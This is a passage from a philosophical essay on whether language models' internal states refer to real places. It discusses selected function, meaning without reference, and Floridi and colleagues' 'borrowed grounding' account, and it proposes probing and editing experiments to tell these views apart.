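But the workers can only rank answers by what they believe. If a worker checks the latitude of Eskby in the encyclopedia with the misprint, the training rewards 19° and penalises the correct 9°. It is therefore unclear whether the state was selected for tracking where Eskby is or what the workers would approve of. Where the workers are right, the two functions can't be told apart. Philosophers have long argued about a similar case, a frog that snaps at any small dark moving object. Its visual state could be about flies or about small dark things, and in a pond full of flies its evolutionary history fits both.

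The argument also doesn't cover Gurnee and Tegmark's results, because the Llama-2 models they probed had learned only to predict text. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest, more tentatively, that prediction alone may be enough for reference in restricted domains such as board games, where tracking the board is an efficient way to predict the next move. They also suggest that examples in a prompt could temporarily set a standard of correctness, as when a model matches colour names to colour codes.

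CLIP learns to match photographs with captions, but on their account, surprisingly, nothing in that training seems to give its states the function of tracking the world. Connecting a language model to a robot may not help either. In a system called SayCan, a language model turns a request such as "bring me an apple" into a list of steps for a robot. The robot's successes and failures don't train the language model, so they can't change the function of its states.

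In a later blog post, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that newer robot models are different. These models train on images, language and movements together, and training preserves some of their internal states because those states help the robot's actions succeed.

Wojciech Kryszak, in a comment on that post, objects that people also tune the simple controllers that keep machines at a set speed or temperature. A controller's internal states also guide successful behaviour, so he asks what the difference is. A supporter could answer that the controller represents temperature in a minimal way. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that having states with content doesn't require a mind or any understanding. If so, showing that a model's states refer to Lagos would establish much less than many people expect. Cojocariu, in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, argues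 that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved.

### Meaning without reference

Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue instead that meaning comes from the relations between a system's internal states, not from a connection to things outside it. The word "and", for example, doesn't name anything, and its meaning seems to lie in the inferences it allows. Someone can also understand a fictional name like "Mordor" although there is no such place.

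On this view, the Middle-earth map is not a problem. A model grasps "Mordor" or "Lagos" if it draws the right conclusions about it. But grasping a word in this sense doesn't settle whether the model's "Lagos" is about a city in Nigeria. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept the view for logical words. For other words, they raise a worry close to Newman's, that many coherent networks of concepts are possible and something has to select the ones that fit our world.

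Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, object that human concepts get their roles from perception, action and social practice, so a network that copies those roles from text only imitates them. They also reject Gubelmann's argument that training with feedback lets models take part in rule-governed uses of language, and that this is enough for meaning. In their view, taking part requires being able to give reasons and be responsible for one's claims, so a model that people use within such a practice is not itself a participant.

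### Borrowing from the authors

Floridi and colleagues have a positive account as well. They compare two ways of getting from a question to claims about the world. A person can read reliable texts and interpret them, or she can put the question to a language model and interpret its output. For a person in situation h, the first route gives a set of claims P_human(h) and the second gives P_AI(h). The model's answer is sound if

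P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

which means that it contains nothing an ideal reader could not have got from the texts. If a model lists soil among the things that photosynthesis needs, and the texts don't support this, the claim about soil is a hallucination.

An ambiguous prompt calls for a stricter test. Someone who asks "Where is Lagos?" could be planning a trip to Nigeria or to Portugal. The answer is safe only if every claim in it is true of both places, such as that Lagos is on the coast.

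People also connect to the world through experience, while the model's only connection is through text. Floridi and colleagues conclude that language models don't solve the grounding problem but get around it, by using words that human authors have already connected to things. In their view, any link between a model's internal states and real places would also derive from the links those authors made.

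Soundness, as Floridi and colleagues define it, measures agreement with human sources, so it can't serve as an independent check. If every text about Eskby misprints 9° as 19°, a model that repeats 19° is sound, and a model that works out 9° from driving times has hallucinated, unless the ideal reader would have made the same inference. Floridi and colleagues accept that a hallucination in their sense can be true and that a sound answer can be false.

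They also write that models add nothing to the grounding that people provide and can only lose some of it. It is hard to test whether this is true of reference, but the claim looks too strong when applied to information, because researchers used word vectors to identify promising thermoelectric materials that no abstract had connected with thermoelectricity.

The hardest question for this view is why people can refer to things they know about only from others if models cannot. Most people know where Lagos is only from others. A woman in Oslo who has never been to Africa and learned the city's position from an atlas can still think about Lagos. Floridi and colleagues allow for cases like hers, saying that authors can be connected to Paris through "indirect testimony", for example by reading historical documents.

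One answer draws on Harnad's argument that someone who can already recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a description, and could then identify one at first sight. The woman in Oslo has never seen Lagos, but she has seen other cities and coasts, and she has walked north. A text-only model has no such experience to build on. She could also fly to Lagos and check what she says about it, and Floridi and colleagues would add that she can be asked to defend it.

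Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that a model's complete dependence on people's reports is an important difference from living things. They deny that it rules out reference, which in their view depends on whether the model's states have meaning of their own, regardless of whether other minds helped them get it.

The two sides agree on most of the facts but disagree about whether every learner needs some direct contact with the world, or whether it is enough that somebody further up the chain had it. Both answers have awkward consequences. If direct contact with any object is necessary and sufficient for a learner to start referring, a robot that had handled only cups and blocks in one laboratory might be able to refer to Lagos, while a text-only model trained on exactly the same sentences about Lagos could not. If contact further up the chain is enough, we still need to explain what the parrot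 lacks.

Knowledge may require more than reference does. Many philosophers think that we learn from testimony only if we would notice signs that the speaker is unreliable. The woman in Oslo, for example, would trust an atlas over a joke website. Experiments can test whether models discount unreliable writers in the same way. The results would bear on whether models know where Lagos is, not on whether they can refer to it.

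### Which experiments would matter?

The views make different demands on decoding, accuracy and use, so the same experiment can be important for one and irrelevant to another.

| View | What reference requires | Evidence that would count |
|---|---|---|
| Harnad, Bender and Koller | A link to the senses or to intentions, which decoding, accuracy and use can't replace | Failure on practical questions about new objects would support it. Success removes that support but doesn't refute it |
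| Matching structure | Accurate relations that the model uses | An edit that moves a town within its country should change which towns the model says are nearest. No change would count against it |
| Chain of names | A history of human use, with no need for an accurate or even decodable position | Where two towns share a name, the model should keep the two histories apart. Blending the towns would count against it |
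| Selected function | Decodable information that the model uses, selected because it tracks the world. Accuracy is not required | When the people giving feedback make known mistakes, the model's states should follow the facts. Following the mistakes would count against it |
| Relations between concepts | Use in inference. Reference to a place is not needed for meaning | Consistent conclusions after an edit would support it, for real and fictional places alike |
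| Borrowed grounding | The authors' own contact with the world. The model can be accurate without referring independently | Reliable success where the authors are silent or wrong would show that the model adds information, but not that it refers independently |

Researchers could run the feedback experiment now. They could invent a country, have a program calculate the positions of 1,000 towns, and train a model on sentences about the distances between them. People or a program would then rank the model's answers using an answer key that places every coastal town too far north. After training the model on this feedback, the researchers could probe its activations for the positions of coastal towns that the feedback never mentioned. If those positions had also shifted north, and the model used them to answer questions, the training would have selected internal states that track the key. If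 only the written answers had shifted, the feedback would have changed what the model writes but not where it represents the towns.

Some questions would remain whatever the result. Suppose that a novelist invents a town, a surveyor describes a real one, and by coincidence they write exactly the same words. Two copies of a network are then trained from the same starting point, one on the novel and the other on the survey. The finished networks will be identical, so every probe will return the same score and every edit will have the same effect. On the naming view, however, only the network trained on the survey can refer to the town. A researcher could tell which network that is only by investigating where the text came from.

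A probe also couldn't settle exactly what a state refers to, even if we knew that it referred to something. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that models have contents that don't match human concepts. The state that we read as the latitude of Lagos might instead stand for the city's closeness to a set of reference towns, or for some unnamed combination of climate, language and distance. A latitude probe could score well in all these cases. Edits can rule out some of these alternatives, for instance by changing the climate signal while leaving the distances alone. But researchers can only test alternatives that somebody has thought of, and the probe's labels come from human concepts.
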